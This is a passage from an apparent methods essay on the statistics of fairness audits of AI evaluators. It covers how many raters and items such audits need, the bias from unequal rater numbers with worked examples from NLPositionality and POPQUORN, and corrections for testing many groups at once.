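If raters' agreement rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes at least 41 raters per group (2 × 7.84 × 0.08² / 0.05² = 40.1), however many items each rater judges. The minimum falls to about 10 raters per group if the standard deviation is 4 points and rises to about 90 if it is 12 points. Detecting a 2-point gap with a standard deviation of 8 points takes at least about 250 raters per group (author's calculations).

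The next table shows the minimum detectable gap, in percentage points, for panels of different sizes. It assumes standard deviations of 8 points for the rater effects and 7 points for the group-by-item effects, and a residual variance of 0.10 (author's calculations from invented but plausible values).

| Raters per group | 100 items | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
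| 10 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 41 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Ten raters judging 1,000 items and 100 raters judging 100 items both produce 10,000 ratings per group, but the larger panel can detect a gap less than half as big. With 10 raters per group, the power to detect a 5-point gap stays below 30% even with unlimited items. The figures for 5 and 10 raters are somewhat optimistic because they use a critical value of 1.96, which is correct only for large samples. With 5 raters per group, the critical value should be about 2.3.

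The earlier calculation that 464 comments could reveal a 5-point gap between men and women therefore holds if a different man and a different woman label each comment, but not if the same few people label them all.

Judd and colleagues found that many psychologists assume enough participants will guarantee adequate power, and neglect the number of stimuli. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 stimuli. Evaluations of AI systems often have the opposite imbalance, with hundreds of items and a few raters.

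An auditor can leave out the rater term only if the claim concerns the particular people on the panel. For example, a company with 12 trained reviewers may want to know whether its evaluator agrees more with six of them than with the other six. The panel is then the whole population, and more items make the answer more precise. A claim about women or Spanish speakers also covers people who were not on the panel, so the auditor has to keep the rater term.

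The auditor can estimate the rater variance from a pilot study, but the raw spread of agreement rates overstates it because it includes chance variation. If each pilot rater judges 50 items and the average agreement rate is 85%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. An observed standard deviation of 9.5 points then implies a true standard deviation of about 8, because 9.5² − 5² is roughly 8² (author's calculation). A hierarchical model can make this correction and estimate the other variance components at the same time.

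For correlations and other measures that are not simple averages, the auditor can use a bootstrap that resamples both raters and items. Each repetition randomly draws N items and, separately, R raters from each group, all with replacement. A bootstrap that resamples only items ignores the variation among raters, so its interval is too narrow. Even resampling both is unreliable with only a few raters per group, because they cannot represent the variety in the group.

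### Dividing the budget between raters and items

If everybody rates everything, the variance formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings. The residual term depends only on the total, so the auditor has to balance the other two. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which means that the ratio of raters to items should match the ratio of the variances:

R / N = σ²(rater) / σ²(group×item)

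With the values used in the table and 10,000 ratings per group, the best split is about 114 raters and 88 items, but 100 of each gives practically the same minimum detectable gap of 4.4 points (author's calculations).

Splitting the raters into teams that rate different comments lets the audit detect a smaller gap on the same budget. Suppose the auditor divides 100 men and 100 women into ten teams of 10 men and 10 women, and gives each team its own 100 comments. Each person still rates 100 comments, so the cost is unchanged, but the audit covers 1,000 comments instead of 100. The minimum detectable gap falls from 4.4 to 3.5 points (author's calculation). Every comment still needs ratings from both men and women, because otherwise the item effects no longer cancel.

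Judd and colleagues show that this example follows a general rule. When each person gives the same number of ratings, a crossed design, in which everyone judges the same items, always has less power than a nested design, in which each person judges different items. A fully nested design may need too many items, so they recommend batches as a compromise. The auditor should assign people and items to batches at random. If one team instead consists of volunteers from a single website, for example, differences between teams add another source of variation, and the number of teams then limits the power.

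Taken to its extreme, this argument favors recruiting a new person for every rating. Recruitment and training make that too expensive. Suppose that recruiting and instructing one person costs as much as c ratings. If items are plentiful, the best number of items per rater is

m = √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of items per person, based on the cost of recruiting and training each person, measured in ratings (c), and the correlation between ratings by the same person (ρ). If c is 20 and ρ is 0.05, each person should rate about 19 or 20 items. Ten people rating 300 items each would cost as much as 3,200 ratings and be worth 188 independent ones. For the same money, 80 people could rate 20 items each, producing only 1,600 ratings but worth about 820 independent ones. If training is expensive and c is 100, the best number rises to about 44 items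 per person (author's calculations).

### One rating per item or many

Researchers have studied the trade-off between items and raters mainly to decide how to compare two AI systems. Some recommend one rating per item, while others recommend up to 100.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 117 comparisons from papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. Most experiments used 3 ratings per item, and 69% used 100 items or fewer. The paper estimated power by simulating experiments in which every worker rated every item, using the variation between workers and between items from several large sets of human ratings. With variation typical of most of these datasets, 3 workers and 100 items gave adequate power only if the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even in the datasets with less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items required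 10 or more workers.

The variance components behind those simulations give a minimum detectable difference of 0.19 for 3 workers and 100 items, in line with the simulations (author's calculations). Differences in how much workers prefer one system to the other account for 86% of the variance. Using 1,000 items with the same 3 workers would therefore lower the minimum only to 0.18, while using 10 workers with the original 100 items would lower it to 0.11.

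Steen and Markert found the same pattern in their ratings of summaries. They kept the study at 100 articles and 3 judgments per summary and varied the number of raters from 3 to 75. Power dropped sharply when there were few raters. For the same total number of judgments, power was always higher when each rater judged different articles than when several raters judged the same ones, most of all in small studies. They concluded that studies comparing systems gain nothing from repeated judgments of the same summary.

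Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion with professional translators. One rating each for n documents consistently gave more stable rankings of translation systems than two ratings each for half as many documents. Their data cover 181 documents, translated by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators, from a pool of 7 for German and 6 for Chinese, marked the errors in each translation. To measure stability, they drew many small simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often two studies agreed, which required every significant difference between systems in one study to have the same direction in the other.

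Riley and colleagues note that they could not test more than three ratings per item, and that their advice may not apply to less expert raters. Their measure is also of little help in deciding how many raters to recruit, because the simulated studies all drew on the same six or seven translators. The simulations show whether a ranking would hold if the study were repeated with that pool, but a new pool might have ranked the systems differently.

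By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that, with a fixed total number of responses, collecting up to 100 per item could give more reproducible results than spreading them over more items. For many common metrics, 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for reliable significance tests. These results come from statistical models fitted to seven datasets, which were used to simulate human ratings and the responses of two AI models, one that matched the human distribution and one that deviated from it.

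The choice of metric explains much of this disagreement. Riley and colleagues rank systems by their average scores over many documents, and a second rating of the same document adds less to such an average than a rating of a new one. One of Homan and colleagues' main metrics is mean absolute error, which compares the average human rating of each item with the model's average response to it. Noise in either average inflates the error.

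Suppose that responses to an item are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 5 human and 5 model responses per item, even a perfect model has a mean absolute error of 0.50. A model that scores every item 0.3 points too high has an error of 0.56, so the two are hard to tell apart. With 100 of each, the errors are 0.11 and 0.30, so the difference grows from 0.06 to 0.19 (author's calculations).

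A fairness audit that calculates percent agreement with individual ratings needs only one rating per item from each group, provided that many raters share the work. An audit that compares the evaluator with a group's average, majority label or distribution of ratings needs several ratings of every item from each group.

### What changes when a simulation keeps track of raters

Homan and colleagues treated the responses to each item as an anonymous sample, so no rater in their simulation was consistently harsh or lenient. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study from the same research group made a similar assumption. That study of five datasets with categorical labels also favored more ratings per item, and found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if each item had more than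 10.

In the newer work, Pandita and colleagues removed the assumption by resampling real ratings with known raters. They used three datasets:

- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged every one for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.
- The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with the same people judging each batch of 20 comments.

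Every simulation compared two artificial models. One drew its answers from the human ratings, and a worse one did the same but had a fixed share of its answers changed at random. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings at which a test could distinguish the two models at p < 0.05.

The ratings were sampled in three ways. S1 draws a set of items and a set of raters and keeps each rater's ratings of all the chosen items, so individual habits carry over from item to item. S2 draws raters separately for each item, without tracking their identities. S3 draws whole batches, then items and raters within each batch. DICES was sampled with S1 and S2, the toxicity data with S2 and S3, and D3code with S2 only, so schemes can be compared only within the first two datasets.

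The next table gives the smallest successful budgets, with the number of ratings per item in brackets. Accuracy compares majority labels, and mean absolute error compares the shares of raters who chose each label.

| Dataset and scheme | Accuracy, 30% changed | Mean absolute error, 30% changed | Accuracy, 20% changed | Mean absolute error, 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, S1 | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | none up to 50,000 | 2,500 (100) |
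| DICES, S2 | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) | 25,000 (20) | 1,000 (80) |
| D3code, S2 | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 25,000 (100) | 2,500 (100) |
| Toxicity, S2 | 500 (1) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (1) | 1,000 (8) |
| Toxicity, S3 | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 5,000 (1) | 2,500 (10) |

Keeping track of raters made the models harder to distinguish. On DICES with 30% of answers changed, accuracy required the same budget under both schemes, but the p-value was 0.045 under S1 and 0.019 under S2. With 20% changed, the difference in accuracy never reached significance under S1, even with 50,000 ratings. The budget for the F1-score, another measure based on majority labels, rose from 5,000 ratings to 50,000. On the toxicity data, drawing whole batches doubled the budget for some metrics and multiplied it by five for others.

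These budgets are too low for planning a fairness audit. On DICES under S1, the 5,000 ratings for accuracy were enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points, three times the 5-point gap in the examples above. Pandita and colleagues also looked for significance without setting a target level of power.

The simulation spread the worse model's errors at random across all items, but real evaluators usually fail on particular kinds of content. The simulated difference therefore varied little from item to item, leaving almost no group-by-item term in the variance formula. This probably favored designs with few items and many ratings per item. For example, the DICES budget of 1,000 ratings, at 100 per item, covers only 10 conversations.

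The low budgets for the toxicity data are probably due in part to the method. Each comment has only five raters, and the simulation draws both the human labels and the better model's answers from them. It often picks the same person for both, which guarantees that the two answers agree. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that drawing repeatedly from a small pool is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. When they reduced DICES to five raters, its p-values resembled those of the toxicity data.

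### From comparing two models to comparing two groups

All of these studies compare AI systems, and Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work. The studies' findings about clustering also apply to fairness audits, but their sample sizes do not. When the same people judge two models, a harsh rater scores both harshly, so most of that harshness cancels in the comparison. In an audit that compares groups of raters, each person belongs to only one group, so the harshness does not cancel and the full rater variance adds to the uncertainty of the comparison.

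Suppose raters' agreement rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each rater's rates for two models correlate at 0.8. With unlimited items, about 8 raters would then be enough to detect a 5-point difference between the models. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups of raters would take 41 in each group, or 82 in all (author's calculation).

Audits of item groups resemble comparisons of models in this respect, because the same raters can judge both groups of items. For R raters and N items per group, the formula of Judd and colleagues becomes

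variance of the gap = 2σ²(rater×group)/R + 2σ²(item)/N + 2σ²(residual)/(NR)

The raters' general tendency to agree or disagree with the evaluator cancels out of the agreement gap between groups. The rater×group term covers only differences in how raters treat the two groups of items, for example if some teachers mark language learners more strictly than other teachers do. Each item belongs to only one group, so the full item variance remains, and adding items usually helps more than adding raters. With too few raters, though, adding items may not be enough. If the same three teachers mark every essay, their shared attitude toward language learners could look like an agreement gap, and more essays would not correct it.

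The advice to have the same rater judge competing systems also applies to fairness audits. In Riley and colleagues' German data, assigning all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the stability of the rankings, compared with assigning translations without any grouping. In an audit that compares groups of items, the equivalent is to give every rater items from both groups. If one set of teachers marked the native speakers' essays and another marked the learners', differences between the teachers would add to the error in the estimated gap.

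When comparing two rater groups, collecting one rating per item from each group works only if the items are spread across many people in each group. Rating more items cannot make up for too few people in a group, which easily happens when a panel is divided into several groups. DICES has an unusually large panel for a dataset in which every rater rated every item, but four equal groups of its 123 raters would have about 31 people each, fewer than the 41 needed in the example.

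## How unequal rater numbers create false gaps

Having few raters makes an audit imprecise, and an unequal number in each group can also bias it if the auditor compares the evaluator with each group's average rating. An average of ten ratings contains less noise than an average of two, so the evaluator correlates better with the group that has more raters, even if it agrees equally well with both. Collecting more items makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

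### Attenuation and the Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose every item has a true group rating, the average that would result if everybody in the group rated it. One person's rating is this value plus noise from that person's severity, taste and attention. If V is the variance of the true group ratings across items and E is the variance of the noise, the reliability of a single rating is q = V / (V + E). Averaging the ratings of K people divides the noise variance by K and leaves V unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore V / (V + E/K), which can be rewritten as the Spearman–Brown formula:

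reliability of K ratings = Kq / (1 + (K − 1)q)

Noise in the averages lowers their correlation with anything else. This effect is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is the one the auditor would find with unlimited raters. Randomness in the evaluator's own scores also lowers the correlation, but by the same factor in both groups, so the formula doesn't need a term for it here.

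The table shows the effect for a true correlation of 0.80 and a single-rating reliability of 0.40 (author's calculations).

| Ratings per item | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The correlation would be 0.75 for a group with ten ratings per item and 0.60 for a group with two. If each group rated a separate set of 300 items, the difference would be statistically significant about nine times in ten, even though no real gap exists (author's calculation).

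### A worked example: NLPositionality

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied whose judgments language datasets and models reproduce. They recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. In one of the two tasks, 612 people rated how socially acceptable situations such as "telling a woman what to do" were, on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. The 300 situations came from an existing dataset that labeled them as controversial. The researchers offered each volunteer 25 situations and asked only people in the United States about their ethnicity.

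The researchers averaged each demographic group's ratings of each situation and correlated the averages with the labels from several systems, including GPT-4. They concluded that datasets and models align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. People from English-speaking countries, White people, college-educated people and people in their twenties also supplied the most ratings in their respective categories.

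GPT-4's correlation was 0.70 with White raters and 0.57 with Black raters. White raters gave 3,102 ratings, or about 10.3 per situation, and Black raters gave 465. Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of raters, was 0.55 within the White group and 0.52 within the Black group. If α is taken as the reliability of a single rating, the calculation runs as follows (author's calculations, here and in the rest of this example):

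1. The White averages have a reliability of 10.3 × 0.55 / (1 + 9.3 × 0.55) = 0.93.
2. GPT-4's true correlation with White raters is then 0.70 / √0.93 = 0.73.
3. The published p-values imply that Black raters covered only about 240 of the 300 situations, which makes 1.9 ratings per covered situation and a reliability of 0.68.
4. If GPT-4's true correlation with Black raters were also 0.73, the observed one would be 0.73 × √0.68 = 0.60.

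Some situations had several ratings from Black volunteers and others had only one, and the situations with one rating add most of the noise. If the ratings were spread randomly across situations, the effective number of ratings would be about 1.5 per situation, and the predicted correlation would fall to 0.58. The correlation predicted from rater numbers alone is therefore 0.58 to 0.60, close to the observed 0.57.

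The same calculation comes fairly close for the other ethnic groups:

| Group | Ratings | Situations covered (estimate) | α | Observed correlation with GPT-4 | Predicted with equal true agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,102 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.70 | – |
| Asian | 1,160 | 282 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Black | 465 | 240 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Latino | 314 | 188 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Native American | 103 | 83 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

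No observed value is more than about one and a half standard errors from its prediction.

The calculation assumes that Krippendorff's α is a reasonable estimate of single-rating reliability and that the situations Black volunteers covered resemble the rest. It also assumes that the raters are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally reliable and equally correlated with one another. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the Spearman–Brown formula for a panel of five AI judges. It treats exchangeability as only approximate and the result as an upper bound because the judges came from different providers.

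Despite the close match, GPT-4 may have agreed better with one group than the other. With 240 situations, the 95% interval for the observed correlation of 0.57 is about 0.48 to 0.65. Correcting both ends for attenuation gives a true correlation between 0.58 and 0.79, compared with 0.73 for White raters. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores variation between people. The 465 ratings would come from 19 people if each rated 25 situations, or from 25 people at the study's average of 18.5 ratings each. The data are compatible with no gap, a substantial gap against Black raters, or a small one in their favor.

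The asterisks in the published results mark correlations that differ significantly from zero after a correction for multiple tests. They do not show whether two groups differ from each other. GPT-4's correlation with Pacific Islander raters was 0.62 but has no asterisk, because it is based on 38 ratings, while the lower correlation with Black raters has an asterisk.

Attenuation can also hide a gap. In the study's second task, on hate speech, GPT-4's correlations with White and Black raters were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.37. The Black group again had far fewer ratings, and its α was lower (0.34 versus 0.44). After correction, the correlations are about 0.42 for White raters and 0.54 for Black raters. This difference of 0.12 is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the study doesn't provide good evidence either that GPT-4 agreed better with Black raters or that it agreed equally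 with both groups.

### The same pattern in POPQUORN

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of ratings by people chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness. Pei and Jurgens compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores that human annotators had given the same comments in an earlier study. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They took this as a sign that the earlier annotators were probably White.

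Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset's raters are 79% White, 13% Black and 8% Asian. A typical comment therefore had about seven ratings from White raters, one from a Black rater and often none from an Asian rater. The overall α was only 0.29, so a single rating is mostly noise. If all three groups agreed equally well with the earlier scores, rater numbers alone would produce correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the two smaller groups (author's calculation, using the overall α for every group). The inference about who the earlier annotators were is therefore weak.

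### Measures that compare whole distributions

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 base models, trained only to continue text, and 12 instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. All 23 were open-weight. The three tasks, two of which come from POPQUORN, covered the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. When the prompt contained no demographic information, the models' predicted distributions were on average closer to those of White raters than to those of Black raters. The gap was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruct models, on the scale from 0 to 1 based on the earth mover's distance.

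This measure can also be unfairly low for small groups. Suppose a group's true ratings of a comment are split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% across the five points of the scale, and a model predicts exactly this split. The model's expected similarity is 0.88 with seven ratings from the group but only 0.70 with one, because a single rating puts the whole group on one point of the scale. A model that puts all its probability on the middle point has an expected similarity of 0.80 in both cases (author's calculations).

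The bias from unequal rater numbers is largest when predictions are spread out. On a measure of spread where 0 means a prediction falls entirely on one point and 1 means it is split equally among five, base models averaged 0.919 and instruct models 0.274. Unequal rater numbers should therefore inflate the gaps of base models more than those of instruct models.

Occhipinti and colleagues checked this by density matching. For each text, they kept one randomly chosen rating per group, recalculated the gaps, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. They kept only one because many texts had just one rating from a Black or Asian rater. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed sign. The instruct models' gaps shrank too, but the racial gaps stayed positive in all 12 models. They concluded that unequal rater numbers caused most of the base models' gaps, and they interpret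 only the order of the groups, not the size of the gaps.

The second check, mode accuracy, counts how often a model's most likely answer is also the group's most frequent rating. The base models' gaps largely closed again, while the instruct models' racial gaps mostly grew. This check removes the effect of spread in the model's prediction but not that of rater numbers. In the example above, a model that always picks the middle point matches a single rating 40% of the time. With two ratings, it matches 64% of the time because ties count as matches (author's calculation). Some of the growth could therefore come from White raters having more ratings per text. Density matching is better evidence that rater numbers don't fully explain the instruct models' racial gap.

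### Uncertainty about the raters

Density matching removes a bias, but it does not show how much the gap would change with other raters. Occhipinti and colleagues' confidence intervals do not show this either, because they come from a bootstrap that resamples cells and keeps the same raters. Each cell is the average score for one model, prompt condition, task and demographic group, so the intervals show how much the result depends on the mix of models and tasks.

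All 23 models were compared with the same ratings. Based on the shares Alipour and colleagues report, about 34 Black people rated the comments for offensiveness. If these raters happened to be unusual, every model would show the same gap. Twelve models with gaps in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence than twelve studies with different raters.

Suppose a model's average similarity to each rater has a standard deviation of 0.08 across raters. With 34 Black and about 207 White raters, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.015 from the choice of raters alone. The instruct models' White–Black gap of 0.023 on offensiveness would then not be significant. The gap of 0.047 averaged over three tasks would probably still be significant, since more people contributed to it (author's rough calculations).

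Occhipinti and colleagues resampled raters in another part of the study, which measured how adding a demographic group's profile to the prompt changes a model's similarity to that group. The intervals hardly changed. But when a group has only one rating of a text, resampling returns the same rating every time, so the bootstrap assigns no uncertainty to the least certain kind of rating. The researchers consider these cases covered by density matching, which equalizes the number of ratings but cannot show how another rater would have rated the text.

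*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace one human rater on a panel. The test repeatedly draws random items and the same number of ratings, at least three, for each. It then replaces one rating per item with the model's and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a small margin. This equalizes rating counts but never uses rater identities, so the test can be used on the many datasets that omit them. Its guarantees hold as the number of items grows, so they do not cover the risk that a few people who rated many items were unusual.

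Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately in each demographic group if the model should represent all of them. If the model passed in one group and failed in another, that would not establish an agreement gap, just as a significant result in only one group does not. The model may have failed in the smaller group only because that group had too few items with three ratings.

### Three remedies and their costs

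The simplest remedy is to collect the same number of ratings per item from both groups, or to discard the extra ratings afterward. In NLPositionality, discarding would remove about 85% of the White raters' ratings. It would also leave both correlations attenuated, so a true gap would look smaller than it is. With one rating per item and a reliability of 0.52, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.07 (author's calculations).

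If the members of one group disagree more among themselves, their average rating is less reliable than another group's, even when both groups give the same number of ratings. Alipour and colleagues treat agreement within a group as a separate confounder. With the α values from the hate speech task and one rating per item, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.40 for White raters and 0.35 for Black raters (author's calculation).

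The second remedy is to divide each group's correlation by the square root of its reliability, as in the worked example. This uses all the ratings and allows for different levels of agreement within the groups. But the auditor has to estimate the reliability, which requires at least two ratings for some items, and the estimate is least certain in small groups. If the α of 0.52 among Black raters in NLPositionality were really 0.42, the corrected correlation with GPT-4 would rise from 0.69 to 0.75. If it were 0.62, the corrected correlation would fall to 0.65 (author's calculations). The corrected figure for White raters is 0.73, so which group has the higher correlation depends on an α that the study could estimate only roughly. For Pacific Islander raters, α was 0, so the correction would require dividing by zero.

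*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) faced a similar problem when comparing correlations between psychological scales in models and in 272 Taiwanese participants. It corrected only the human correlations for unreliability. When it applied the correction to 16 short subscales instead of whole scales, the result depended on the reliability cutoff for excluding a subscale. An auditor who corrects for unreliability should also report the uncorrected correlations and show how the gap changes over a plausible range of reliabilities.

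The correction also assumes that disagreement within a group is noise. This makes sense if the auditor wants to know how well the evaluator tracks the group's average opinion. But if the group contains two camps with opposing views, the evaluator may have a high corrected correlation with the average and still agree with neither camp.

The third remedy uses the larger group to find out what gap rater numbers alone would produce. For NLPositionality, it would work like this:

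1. Draw as many White raters at random as there are Black raters, and keep all the ratings each person gave.
2. Calculate GPT-4's correlation with the averages of this small group.
3. Repeat this several thousand times to see how much the correlation varies among equally small groups of White raters.
4. Check whether the observed correlation with Black raters falls outside the middle 95% of these results.

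Comparing the small group with random groups of the same number of raters, drawn from the larger group, requires no reliability formula. It accounts for variation between raters because each person's ratings stay together. The random groups should also cover about as many items as the small group, with a similar number of ratings per item. The method requires rater identities and a much larger comparison group, since otherwise the random groups overlap heavily and vary too little. It shows whether the small group stands out, but not how large the true gap is, and the group could also stand out because its raters agree with each other more or less than raters in the comparison group do. A closely related method shuffles the group labels among all the raters and can be extended to tests of many groups.

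An auditor who doesn't need group averages can avoid the bias by comparing the evaluator with individual ratings. Percent agreement with individual ratings does not, on average, depend on the number of raters, although more raters make the estimate more precise.

### The matched gap and contested items

Averaging can also distort comparisons between an evaluator and humans, because a pooled label is easier to agree with than individual ratings. He et al. subtract the evaluator's agreement with the pooled label from human agreement, so a positive gap means that humans do better. The raw gap measures human agreement as raters' agreement with one another, while the matched gap uses each rater's agreement with the median of the others.

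How human agreement is measured can matter a great deal on contested items. In one dataset, six people rated how well 400 short notes explained a change to a computer program. On the 200 notes where the ratings differed by two points or more, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40. Most of GPT-4's apparent lead came from this difference in comparison. When individual raters were compared with the median of the others, their agreement was 0.57, and the remaining gap of 0.06 was not significant.

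The matched gap can still mislead when the same ratings are used to select contested items and to measure human agreement. Some items look contested only because chance pushed the ratings apart. Selecting them lowers measured human agreement, but the evaluator's scores play no part in the selection. On summaries of computer code that all three raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo still had a matched lead of 0.43. He et al. then used one of the raters as the judge instead and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. The human judge had a similar lead, 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python, so the selection alone could explain the model's apparent superiority.

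With six or more raters, one half of the panel can select the contested items and the other half can supply the human baseline. For the notes on program changes, this split reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03. A fairness auditor focusing on items that divide a group needs to split the panel in the same way or select the items using information from outside it, as Santy and colleagues did with the controversial situations.

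A matched baseline for each demographic group would show how well the evaluator does compared with a typical member of that group. But the evaluator is scored against all K of the group's ratings for an item, and each human against only the other K − 1. With a single-rating reliability of 0.52, this mismatch raises the evaluator's correlation relative to the human one by about 15% when there are two ratings per item, but by less than 1% when there are ten (author's calculation). The evaluator would then seem to do better, compared with humans, in groups with fewer raters. As a check, He and colleagues removed this mismatch by scoring the held-out rater and the evaluator against the same remaining ratings. They advise having at least four raters per item, which the smaller groups in NLPositionality and POPQUORN rarely had.

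## Testing many groups at once

An audit often compares more than two groups, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. The raters in DICES, for example, fall into ten groups by race and gender, which form 45 pairs. Suppose an evaluator agrees equally well with all ten groups, and the auditor tests every pair at the 5% level. If the groups are equal in size, the chance of at least one false positive is about 63% (author's calculation). It would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%, if the tests were independent, but they are not, because each group appears in nine pairs. Testing several measures of agreement, or adding age groups, raises the chance of a false positive further.

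### Three corrections on one list of p-values

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant results that are false positives. An auditor has to decide which of the two to control.

Suppose an auditor compares each of ten groups with everyone else and gets the p-values below (invented data). Without a correction, six of the ten gaps are significant at the 5% level.

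| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
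| 9 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.005 here, and only the smallest p-value passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. Here 0.001 and 0.0053 pass and 0.016 fails, so two gaps are significant. Both methods keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another. Holm's method never finds fewer significant gaps than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for testing, although Bonferroni is easier to use for planning a sample.

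The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, apply it to fairness audits in three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the highest rank k at which the p-value is no larger than (k/m) × 0.05.
3. Flag every group up to and including that rank.

In the example, the highest such rank is 5, because 0.024 is below 0.025. The procedure therefore flags five groups, including the one at rank 3, whose p-value of 0.016 is above its own threshold. On average over many audits, no more than 5% of flags should be false, although the share in a single audit may be much higher. This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense.

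### The price in items and raters

A stricter threshold requires more data. With a Bonferroni correction over 10 tests, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and 80% power requires (2.81 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 1.7, times as many observations. Over 45 tests, the critical value is 3.26 and the factor is about 2.1. Distinguishing 85% agreement from 80% therefore requires 903 items per group in a single test, about 1,530 with 10 tests, and about 1,940 with 45. An auditor who corrects for 10 tests but uses only 903 items per group has a 50% chance of detecting the gap, and with 45 tests the chance is 32% (author's calculations, here and in the next two paragraphs).

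The same factors apply to the minimum number of raters. In the earlier example, where raters' agreement rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, an audit needed at least 41 raters per group to detect a 5-point gap. That minimum rises to 69 after correcting for 10 tests and to 87 for 45 tests.

Correcting for many tests also raises the number of items a group needs before a test can flag it. In the earlier example of an evaluator that matches 90% of labels overall, a group with a perfect score needed at least 35 items for the result to be significant. The chance of n matches in a row is 0.9ⁿ, so the minimum rises to 57 items with 10 tests and 72 with 45.

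The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure loses less power than Bonferroni when many gaps are real, because each small p-value loosens the threshold for the others. If only one gap is real, the two lose about the same amount of power.

### All pairs, each group against the rest, or one overall test

The auditor can also reduce the number of tests. Comparing each of ten groups with the other nine combined takes 10 tests, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair, and the large comparison group makes each estimate more precise. A single overall test, such as a chi-square test of whether all ten agreement rates are equal, needs no correction.

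The next table shows the author's calculations of the approximate number of items needed per group for 80% power, with a Bonferroni correction where there are several tests. Agreement is 85% in at least half of the groups and 80% in the rest. In the first two rows, power is the chance of detecting one particular gap.

| Comparison | Tests | One group of ten is 5 points lower | Five groups of ten are 5 points lower |
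|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 1,940 | 1,940 |
| Each group against the rest | 10 | 930 | 3,030 |
| One overall test | 1 | 910 | 360 |

Comparing each group with the rest works well if one group stands out. If five of ten equal-sized groups are 5 points below the other five, each disadvantaged group is only 2.8 points below the rest, because the rest includes the other four disadvantaged groups. If group sizes differ, the rest may consist mostly of the largest group.

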